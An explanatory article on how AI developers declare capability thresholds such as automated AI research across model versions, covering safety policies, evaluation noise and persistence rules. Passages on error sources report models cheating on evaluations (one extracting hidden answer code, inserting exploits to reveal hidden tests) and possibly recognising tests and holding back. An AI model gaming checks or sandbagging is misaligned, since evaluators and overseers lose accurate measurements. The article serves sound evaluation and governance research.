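# Consistency rules for declaring AI capability levels across successive model versions

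## What a capability declaration is and why successive ones can disagree

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety policies that define levels of dangerous or disruptive capability, such as being able to carry out AI research without human help. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company has to guard it better, restrict its release or, in some cases, stop developing it. A capability declaration, which companies also call a determination, is a developer's formal statement that a model has or has not reached such a level. For instance, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that neither model reached its High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

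New versions appear every few months, and the declarations sometimes conflict. Suppose version 2 of a model scores above the cutoff on the developer's test, and the developer declares the capability threshold reached. Version 3 then scores a little below the cutoff. The developer has to state what is now true, but the two scores are compatible with several explanations. Version 3 may lack the ability, it may have the ability but have underperformed in that test run, or version 2 may never have had it and the first declaration was a mistake.

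A capability threshold is a described level of ability that obliges a developer to act once a model reaches it. A model's true capability is what it can do when someone gets the most out of it, which nobody observes directly. A score is the result of one test, run with particular tools and prompts, and is used to estimate true capability. The "line" in the example is a score that the developer chose to represent the threshold.

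Ruling out a threshold requires showing with adequate confidence that a model is below it, which is more than failing to show that it is above. A developer may be unable to show either for weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

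Comparing versions also requires a rule about which ones to compare. A model line is a series of versions in one product tier, rather than all of a developer's models in order of date. A small, cheap model released after a flagship can score lower without any inconsistency.

The last term is hysteresis, which means making the present status depend on the past one. For example, a household thermostat might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so whether the heating is on at 20 degrees depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling. Without the gap, the heating would switch on and off repeatedly. For capability declarations, hysteresis usually means that the threshold for withdrawing a declaration is lower than the threshold for making it.

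Chance error in the scores is the most obvious cause of disagreement between versions, but there are others. Version 3 may really be weaker at the tested work. The testers may have given version 2 better tools or more attempts. The company may also have reworded the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to progress in AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity, because the earlier text could be read either way. High and low scores also differ in how much they show. Under OpenAI's policy, any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives a lower bound on what the model can do. On that view, version 2's high score is fairly direct evidence of ability (luck and leaked test answers aside), while version 3's low score may show only that these testers did not draw out its full ability.

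### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for AI research ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but no replacement appears to have come out since.

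| Policy | Threshold | Current wording, abridged | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Automated R&D, first route | Models "able to fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than about five times the cost | A property of models |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Automated R&D, second route | "Dramatic acceleration": the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities, plausibly owing in large part to automated research | A rate of progress |
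| OpenAI, 2 | Self-improvement, High | Impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", against a 2024 baseline | A property of a model, stated through its effect on staff |
| OpenAI, 2 | Self-improvement, Critical | "Capable of recursively self improving": either a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A property of a model, or a rate of progress |
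| Google, 3.1 | ML R&D acceleration level 1 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A historical fact |
| Google, 3.1 | ML R&D automation level 1 | Able to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" that Google has working on better AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | A property of a model |

Anthropic's doubling condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress. The new pace must also be double the fastest that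 Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

OpenAI's example of its fivefold speed-up is an improvement equal to the step from its model o1 to o3, made in about four weeks. A critical essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months" and doesn't say how to tell when two releases are equivalent steps. The objection to the wording is fair, because two careful people could look at the same year of releases and disagree about whether OpenAI had crossed its own red line.

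### Which thresholds a later version can un-cross

The last column of the table matters because it settles whether a declaration can stop being true.

Version 3 of a model may lack a property that version 2 had, perhaps because the developer trained a smaller model or tuned it for other work. The property can also disappear with no loss of ability, because Anthropic and Google both include cost in the definition. A system that can replace the researchers at a competitive price may no longer do so if it becomes ten times as expensive to run.

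A rate of progress is not a property of any single version, so version 3's test score hardly bears on it. The rate can still return to its old pace the next year if chips run short or the easy ideas run out. Anthropic's criterion can also go unmet because a doubling of the rate counts only if automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly explains much of it.

Google's acceleration level is different. If engineers used a model to speed up AI development and progress did accelerate substantially, that stays true whatever the next version scores, and even if progress slows a year later. Google might discover that it had misread the evidence and that the level had never been crossed. It would then be making a retraction, which is the withdrawal of a declaration that was wrong when made.

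The wording applies to a model, and a newly trained model has not yet been used for anything. Taken literally, this means a stronger successor starts below the level its predecessor reached and stays there until staff use it. Google's glossary partly solves this by counting versions as the same model if their base capabilities stem mainly from the same foundational training run, but the problem remains when a successor comes from a new run. Historical wording also delays declarations, since the company can declare a level only after the acceleration has taken place. Google sets separate "alert thresholds" a little earlier to flag a level that a model may reach before the next full assessment.

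### From numeric lines to judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came close to simply comparing a score with a threshold. For autonomous ability, the threshold was passing half of a set of tasks, and a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of attempts. Anyone with the results could have worked out whether a model had reached the threshold.

The line depended on the tasks that defined it, and by October 2024 Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy. It conceded that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. That month's new version, excerpted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, instead used a checkpoint consisting of a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. It also put the normal pace of AI progress at a 35-fold gain in effective scale per year, the product of 4.2 for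 computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. The last factor was an informal estimate. By May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then at version 2.2, allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but did not quantify that distance.

In version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that it was giving up on pre-set capability levels because they had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. The current policy therefore says that the company cannot specify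 in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

OpenAI uses test scores as evidence for a decision that people make. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", performance levels set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were, and may ask for deeper study. It then sends a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Google's framework also involves "some level of subjective analysis", and for AI research Google may use its own record of speeding up its work as well as tests.

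The latest change is partly a return to measurement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared industry thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) dates the proposal to 30 November 2026. Perplexity averages over a lot of text, so it should fluctuate less than a pass rate on a few dozen tasks. Someone would still have to establish which perplexity corresponds to which ability, and OpenAI expects that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment".

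A consistency rule designed for scores, such as "declare after two results above the line", is of little use when the decision is a judgement of this kind. A company could instead bind itself to keep a declared status until it has ruled out that the successor reaches the threshold. Whether it has "adequate confidence" would still be a matter of judgement, but an inconclusive set of results would leave the declaration standing. A rule could also oblige the company to explain in writing any departure from the previous declaration, and to say whether the model, the test, the wording or the experts' opinion had changed.

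Two current policies already carry a finding forward to later models, but only a finding that the earlier model was below a capability level. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no new safety measures when it distils or fine-tunes a model it had found to be below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. Google repeats its full assessment of a later version only if that version shows a material gain in capability that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Neither provision covers a model that was declared to have reached a level and whose successor scores lower.

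Such rules are limited because the people who judge whether confidence is adequate mostly work for the company that bears the consequences of their answer. The essay on OpenAI's red line notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator. Requiring reasons makes it easier to spot a convenient change of mind but does not prevent it.

### What hangs on a declaration

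A developer can declare a threshold reached too early or too late. A false declaration is one made while true capability is still below the threshold. Detection delay is the time, or the number of versions, between the true crossing and the declaration. The seriousness of each error depends on the duties that follow the declaration, which vary widely between companies and even between levels.

For a model at High in self-improvement, OpenAI specifically requires security controls that meet its High standard. A model at High in cybersecurity needs the same controls, and OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol at that level. Falsely declaring such a model High in self-improvement would therefore add little security work. A false declaration of Critical would be far more disruptive, because the framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.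 For comparison, OpenAI wrote that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, for safety and security work, came at "a real competitive cost".

Google can continue developing a model that reaches either of the AI research levels, but it needs a safety case before it releases the model outside the company or uses it for high-risk internal work. A safety case is a reviewable argument that the risk is acceptably low. The recommended protection for the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy, rises to level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation on a scale from the research institute RAND. Google acknowledges that level 4 may substantially hinder innovation.

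Anthropic attaches looser consequences to its automated R&D threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits at that point to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. Its other duties are firmer. It publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold and omits information that an outsider would need to judge the conclusions, an external reviewer must see the fuller text and comment. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

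Detection delay postpones all of this, leaving the weights under weaker protection in the meantime. Google worries that anyone who obtains a research-capable model could use it to build much more powerful ones quickly. A company can end unneeded security spending when it corrects a false declaration, but it can't undo the theft of weights. This favours declaring early where the main duty is better security. The decision is harder at OpenAI's Critical level, where a false declaration stops development altogether.

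## How noisy scores produce reversals between versions

A developer that judges each version only by its own score will sometimes declare a capability level too early, sometimes declare it too late, and sometimes reverse itself from one version to the next. How often this happens depends mainly on the size of the chance error relative to the real improvement between versions.

### A worked example

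Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a score of 50 on a test with a standard error of 5 points, meaning that chance typically shifts a score by about 5 points. Over six successive versions, true capability rises by 3 points each time and passes the threshold at version 4.

| Version | True capability | Observed score | Chance error | Chance of scoring 50 or more | Status, judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
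| 1 | 42 | 40 | −2 | 5% | No |
| 2 | 45 | 51 | +6 | 16% | Yes |
| 3 | 48 | 46 | −2 | 34% | No |
| 4 | 51 | 54 | +3 | 58% | Yes |
| 5 | 54 | 49 | −5 | 79% | No |
| 6 | 57 | 58 | +1 | 92% | Yes |

The observed scores give no, yes, no, yes, no, yes, while a perfect test would give no for the first three versions and yes for the last three. The developer makes a false declaration at version 2, drops it at version 3, correctly makes it again at version 4, wrongly drops it at version 5 and restores it at version 6. The errors behind these reversals are ordinary in size. The largest in the table is 6 points, or 1.2 standard errors, and errors at least that large occur in about 23% of tests.

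The chances in the table assume that errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. For each version, z = (true capability − 50) / 5 is the distance from the threshold in standard errors, and Φ(z), the share of the bell curve below z, is the chance of scoring 50 or more. For version 2, z is −1 and Φ(−1) is 0.159, or 16%. For version 4, z is 0.2 and the chance is 58%, so a single test would miss this real crossing 42% of the time.

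Versions 1 to 3 are all truly below the threshold, but noise can push any of their scores above it. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of them crosses is 0.945 × 0.841 × 0.655 = 0.521, so the chance of at least one false crossing is 48%. Adding the probabilities of every yes/no pattern over the six versions that includes a reversal gives a 44% chance that the developer will at some point make a declaration and then drop it. A successor that is truly 3 points better scores below its predecessor about one time in three, because the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points (5 × √2).

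These results depend heavily on the errors being independent. If the whole error instead came from the test being too easy or too hard by the same amount for every version, scores would rise by exactly 3 points each time and no declaration would be reversed. The chance of at least one false crossing would be 34%, the same as for version 3 alone, because any error that lifted an earlier version over the line would lift version 3 too. The developer's declarations would be consistent but could still come several versions too early or too late. Real errors are a mixture of independent and shared ones.

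### Few tasks and few runs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its typical spread, into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from the choice of tasks, since another equally good set might have suited the model better or worse. Prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same task on different attempts. Running the same tasks more times averages out prediction variance but does not reduce data variance.

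If a model attempts 100 pass-or-fail tasks once each and passes about half, its score has a standard error of 5 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). Tests of research ability are often smaller. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) has 40 tasks in which agents try to rediscover published findings, and it lists 20 tasks for PaperBench and 7 for RE-Bench, two well-known tests of AI research skills. The same formula gives a standard error of 11 points for 20 pass-or-fail tasks and 19 points for 7, although partial credit reduces it.

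*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run variation using 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its likeliest next word, did not remove the variation. In one pair of such runs, a model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

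Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces the noise, but slowly. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 9 runs per model to detect a 2-point improvement reliably and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

Results on single tasks are much less stable than overall scores. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail when the same model ran twice at temperature zero. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times, and 16 of its 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, presumably because most of the flips cancelled out.

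Some models' results hardly vary between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model earned full marks on 42 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on the other six in none. The tester would learn almost nothing from more runs. But by the formula above, a score from 50 tasks still has a standard error of nearly 5 points as an estimate of how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a more mixed case in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the tasks near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied on the rest.

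When two versions attempt the same tasks, much of the task error cancels in the comparison, because similar models tend to find the same tasks hard. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions. If the comparison ignores that both models answered the same questions, a gap has to reach about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If it accounts for this and averages over repeated attempts, 2 to 4 points is enough. This makes it much easier to tell whether version 3 is better than version 2, but not whether either is above a fixed threshold, because the shared error moves both scores relative to the threshold and repeating the test on the same tasks repeats that error.

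Noise causes reversals when the improvement between versions is small and the scores are near the threshold, but large improvements remain visible. In three rounds of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, an agent's rewards on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while its total varied by 0.6 to 3.9. Hy4-Preview averaged 35.8 and came first in every round, while Hy3 averaged 11.8 and always came last.

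### Errors that more runs leave in place

Error in a score comes partly from chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, and partly from how people build and run the test and how the model behaves during it.

| Source of error | Do more runs average it out? | Do versions tested on the same tasks share it? | How it can lower a score with no loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | No | Largely, if their strengths are similar | The tasks happen to fall on weak spots |
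| Few runs per task | Yes | No | Bad luck |
| Graders | Random slips only | Fixed mistakes, mostly | The grader rejects sound work |
| Test software | No | Only if the software suits them equally | Commands fail or tools work badly |
| Effort spent drawing out ability | No | No, unless the effort suits both equally | Poor prompts or too little tuning |
| Refusals | Mostly no | No | The model declines work it could do |
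| Cheating | No | No | The grader fails a task the model could have done honestly |
| Recognising the test | No | No | The model holds back |

Many tests now use another model as a grader. *InferenceBench* (2026), in which agents have two hours to make a language model run faster, used a judging agent to catch rule-breaking. Agreement between judges was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and a human check of 50 runs found one missed violation and no false alarms. In *AgentLens*, 60.5% of the variance between runs came from whether the agent passed formal checks of its work, not from the judge's scores. Random grading errors therefore look like a modest problem. Systematic errors are harder to notice because they recur in every run. In January, METR (2026) removed 15 of its tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to game or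 the scoring had errors.

The same revision moved METR's tests to a new software system. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On identical tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes under the new system, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. In METR's comparison of task scores, only the difference for o3 and a similar one for GPT-4o were statistically significant. On the revised set of tasks, the gap for o3 almost vanished (116 minutes against 119).

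A bigger effect can come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how well agents can train small language models without help. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one, although the second figure comes from a single run. Settings also matter. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 17.8% at high reasoning effort and 13.8% at medium.

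Testers try to reduce such errors by tuning the set-up to each model, a process known as elicitation. METR first runs a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to pick a scaffold and fix spurious failures. A new version may still be at a disadvantage if testers have had months to learn how to get the best performance from the old one.

A model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it, so training version 3 to be more cautious about hacking, for example, may lower its score on a cyber test without making it less capable. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably had fewer safeguards, judging by its name. Testing both lets an evaluator see how much of a low score comes from refusals.

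The most difficult possibility is that a model recognises a test and deliberately does worse. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. Such awareness is far from proof that a model held back. But a model that did hold back could do so in every run, making its scores misleadingly stable.

### METR's intervals and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

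METR publishes wide 95% confidence intervals with its time horizons. In January 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes (170 to 729) on its newer set of tasks and 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) on the older, smaller set. Its estimate for GPT-5 on the newer set was 214 minutes (117 to 480). METR had earlier reported 162 minutes (75 to 350) for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Any threshold between 170 and 350 minutes would fall inside the current intervals for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and the earlier range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

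These figures allow a rough check on whether the worked example is realistic. The interval for Opus 4.5 implies a standard error of about half a doubling, and METR's January data put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that pace, the example's steps of 3 points, or 0.6 standard errors, equal about four weeks of progress among leading models. Developers that release a version every month or two would be in only a slightly better position than the one in the example. The comparison also overstates the number of reversals, because METR's intervals include chance variation from the choice of tasks, and versions tested on the same tasks share much of that variation.

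Successive versions don't share all of the error that comes from the choice of tasks. In a March 2026 analysis, published after it had corrected a modelling mistake, METR (2026) found that this choice was the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The set has about 230 tasks, of which about 15% are public. Leaving out the public ones changed most models' time horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that difference came from a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR suspects that a few tasks can simply have this much effect on a result. The measured improvement from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 therefore depends heavily on whether the public tasks are included, which seemed to matter little for earlier models.

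The human times that define the scale are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Errors in these times affect every model's score, especially near the top of the scale. Curve-fitting can also lower a model's score when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. A successor that stopped failing short tasks could therefore score lower.

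Cheating has since caused more trouble than any of these. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. METR reported three results:

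| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting an attempt in which the model cheated as a failure assumes it could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Excluding these attempts avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos under the standard method. Under the most generous method, its result is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable.

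METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. If the threshold had been, say, 50 hours, the declaration would have depended on a scoring convention. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can change how often a model cheats, so two equally able versions could get very different scores because one cheated more.

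### Successors that scored lower

*PostTrainBench* contains a real sequence much like the worked example. Each agent had ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small model for a particular test. There were 28 combinations of model and test, and the researchers ran each three times for the leading agents. In order of release, four OpenAI models scored as follows, with the standard deviation between runs:

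| Model | Score (%) | Above a line at 20? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 ± 2.5 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 ± 2.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 17.8 ± 3.6 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 2.4 | Yes |

The line at 20 is hypothetical. The Codex models are specialised for programming, so this is not strictly one series of models. Chance could still account for the whole pattern. The fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Codex is 3.6 points, only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference between two three-run averages. Much of the noise came from one of the seven tests, function calling, where a model has to write correct commands for other software. GPT-5.2's results on that test averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 40.8 points.

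*InferenceBench* found that scores fell between versions in two model families. Its score is the speed-up over a baseline set-up, averaged across four scenarios with three runs each. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.37 times the baseline speed, Opus 4.6 3.89 and Opus 4.7 2.25. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 5.48, GPT-5.4 5.08 and GPT-5.5 4.22. With so few runs, none of these declines is clearly larger than chance would produce.

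A change of instructions had a much larger effect. With the ordinary prompt, Opus 4.7 had passed the checks in only 5 of 12 runs, and any run that ended without a valid, working server counted as no speed-up. The researchers then gave it a prompt with instructions to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, keep a log and save the last 15 minutes for checking, but no guidance on which techniques to use. With this prompt, Opus 4.7 passed in 11 of 12 runs and its speed-up rose to 8.61, above the best score any model had achieved with the ordinary prompt.

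Whether Opus 4.7 had lost any ability depends on what the threshold describes. If it describes true capability, the low score was a failure of elicitation. But *InferenceBench* treats delivering a working server as a core part of the task, and by that standard unreliability is a real weakness, even if a better prompt can fix most of it. Either way, the comparison with Opus 4.6 is unresolved, because the researchers didn't report results for that model with the better prompt. GPT-5.4, the other model they tried with that prompt, improved only from 5.08 to 5.51.

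Later work has separated some of the newer models more clearly. *TrainExplorer* (2026) used one of the small models from *PostTrainBench* and reported 27.48% for GPT-5.5 and 36.48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But scores from different papers are hard to combine, even for the same test. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports *PostTrainBench* scores of 26.21 for GPT-5.4, 6 points above its March score, and 27.80 for GPT-5.5. Comparing the new GPT-5.5 score with the March score for GPT-5.4 would show an improvement of 7.6 points, but the two new scores differ by only 1.6.

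## Requiring repeated crossings before declaring

A single score above the threshold is weak evidence when chance can change a score by more than the improvement from one version to the next. A persistence rule addresses this by counting a result only once it has recurred or lasted. The developer can repeat the test on the same model, wait for later versions to cross the threshold as well, or wait until an effect such as faster research has continued for a stated time.

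### Retesting the same model

Suppose the developer in the worked example gets a score of 51 for version 2, runs the same tasks again, and declares only if the second score also reaches 50. The model gets fresh luck in how it answers, but any error that came from the choice of tasks comes back unchanged. For illustration, split the test's standard error of 5 points into 4 points from the tasks and 3 from the runs (the squares add up: 16 + 9 = 25). Averaging n runs then gives

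standard error = √(4² + 3²/n)

which is 4.3 points for four runs, 4.1 for ten, and never less than 4. Version 3, with a true capability of 48, has a 34% chance of falsely reaching 50 in a single run. Averaging any number of runs lowers that only to 31%.

Whether a retest exposes the false crossing at version 2 depends on where its 6-point error came from. If 5 points came from tasks that happened to suit the model and 1 point from lucky runs, further scores on the same tasks would centre on 50, and half of them would reach the line again. If 1 point came from the tasks and 5 from lucky runs, further scores would centre on 46, and only about 9% would reach the line. If a model's results hardly vary between runs, as with GPT-6 Astra on the computer-use tasks, repeating the same tasks would confirm almost any score, right or wrong.

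Testing on a new set of tasks of the same kind resamples both parts of the error. A different method of testing can also remove mistakes in the grading or the software. OpenAI provides for this with "deep dives", which check its automated test results through expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour), laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold without ordering a deep dive, so this isn't a persistence rule.

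A retesting rule also needs a fixed number of tests. Version 6 is well above the threshold and has a 92% chance of scoring 50 or more on each test. But a developer that wanted to avoid the duties attached to the threshold could keep retesting with new tasks until one score fell below 50. If the errors were independent, it would succeed within five tests about a third of the time (1 − 0.92⁵ = 34%).

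### Counting crossings across versions

The other approach uses the scores of successive versions, which the developer collects anyway. Under a k-consecutive rule, the developer declares the capability once k versions in a row have scored at or above the line. Under an m-of-n rule, the developer declares it once at least m of the last n versions have, which allows for an occasional low score. The scores in the worked example were 40, 51, 46, 54, 49 and 58, against a line of 50, and true capability passed the line at version 4.

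| Rule | When the example's scores first satisfy it |
|---|---|
| One crossing | Version 2, a false declaration |
| Two consecutive | Never |
| Two of the last three | Version 4, the true crossing |
| Three of the last five | Version 6 |

The scores alternate between low and high, so the two-consecutive rule never leads to a declaration, although the last three versions are all truly above the line. The two-of-three rule correctly leads to a declaration at version 4, but partly by luck. It relies on the scores of 51 and 54, and the 51 at version 2 was a false crossing. If version 2 had scored 49, the developer would not have declared until version 6.

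Both rules greatly reduce the chance of a false declaration while capability is still below the line. The chances that versions 1, 2 and 3 score 50 or more are 0.055, 0.159 and 0.345. For two consecutive crossings by version 3, version 2 must cross and at least one of its neighbours must cross too. With independent errors, the chance is

0.159 × (1 − 0.945 × 0.655) = 0.060

or 6.0%. The two-of-three rule also allows versions 1 and 3 to cross while version 2 falls short, which adds 0.055 × 0.841 × 0.345 = 0.016 and brings the total to 7.6%. A developer that declares at the first crossing has a 48% chance of a false declaration over the same three versions. The price is a greater chance of missing a real crossing when it comes.

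If every version had the same chance p of crossing, the chance that a particular k versions in a row all cross would be pᵏ. The chance of at least m crossings among n versions would be the sum, for each i from m to n, of

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i versions out of n. In both formulas the window is fixed. A developer that keeps releasing versions keeps opening new windows, and the risk builds up. Suppose progress stalls and six successive versions all have a true capability of 48. At least one of them would cross the line 92% of the time, and two neighbouring versions would both cross 41% of the time. The low figures in the worked example therefore owe something to steady progress, which leaves few versions just below the line.

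The developer also has to decide which versions count. A small model released between two flagships could break a run of crossings, so the rule should follow one model line. Because the rule counts versions, the time needed to meet it depends on the release schedule. Two consecutive crossings might take a month at one company and half a year at another.

Requiring repeated crossings also doesn't prevent a later reversal. If the developer in the example recalculates its status with every release, under the two-of-three rule it declares at version 4, withdraws at version 5, when the last three scores are 46, 54 and 49, and declares again at version 6. To keep the declaration in place, the developer needs a separate rule for withdrawing it.

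### When versions share errors

The figures of 6.0% and 7.6% assume that one version's error has nothing to do with the next one's. Versions that attempt the same tasks, under the same graders, share some of their errors, so the second crossing partly repeats the luck of the first. The correlation r measures how closely the errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. For two versions whose true capability is exactly at the line,

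chance that both score above the line = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

The formula comes from geometry. If the first version's error is X, the second's can be written as rX + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is an independent random error of the same typical size. On a graph of X against Z, the possible pairs spread evenly in every direction from the centre. Both versions score above the line only in a wedge with an angle of 90 degrees plus the arcsine of r, so the chance that both do is that wedge's share of the full circle.

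| Correlation of errors | Both versions score above the line | Second scores above, if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.8, requiring a second crossing only lowers the chance of a declaration from 50% to 40%. The same happens in the worked example, where the three early versions lie at different distances below the line. The next table gives the chance of a false declaration by version 3, assuming the same correlation between every pair of versions.

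| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 48% | 41% | 34% |
| Two of the last three | 8% | 13% | 16% |
| Two consecutive | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| Three consecutive | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Shared errors lower the risk of a false declaration under the one-crossing rule, because three versions with the same error have fewer separate chances of a false crossing. They raise that risk under the persistence rules, because the later scores are no longer separate evidence. Requiring two consecutive crossings cuts the risk about eightfold when errors are independent, but only about twofold when they are identical.

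Real correlations are probably well above zero, since much of the error comes from the choice of tasks. A developer could lower the correlation by testing each version on new tasks, but comparisons between versions would then be less precise than with shared tasks. It could reasonably use both a fixed set to compare versions and a fresh set to confirm a crossing.

### Thresholds that require a sustained effect

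In OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold for self-improvement, the fivefold speed-up must hold "sustainably for several months". The framework's example of this speed-up is a new model generation every four weeks. At that pace, the condition would require three complete generations if "several months" means three, or six if it means six. The clause is therefore close to a k-consecutive rule in which k depends on how "several months", which is undefined, is read.

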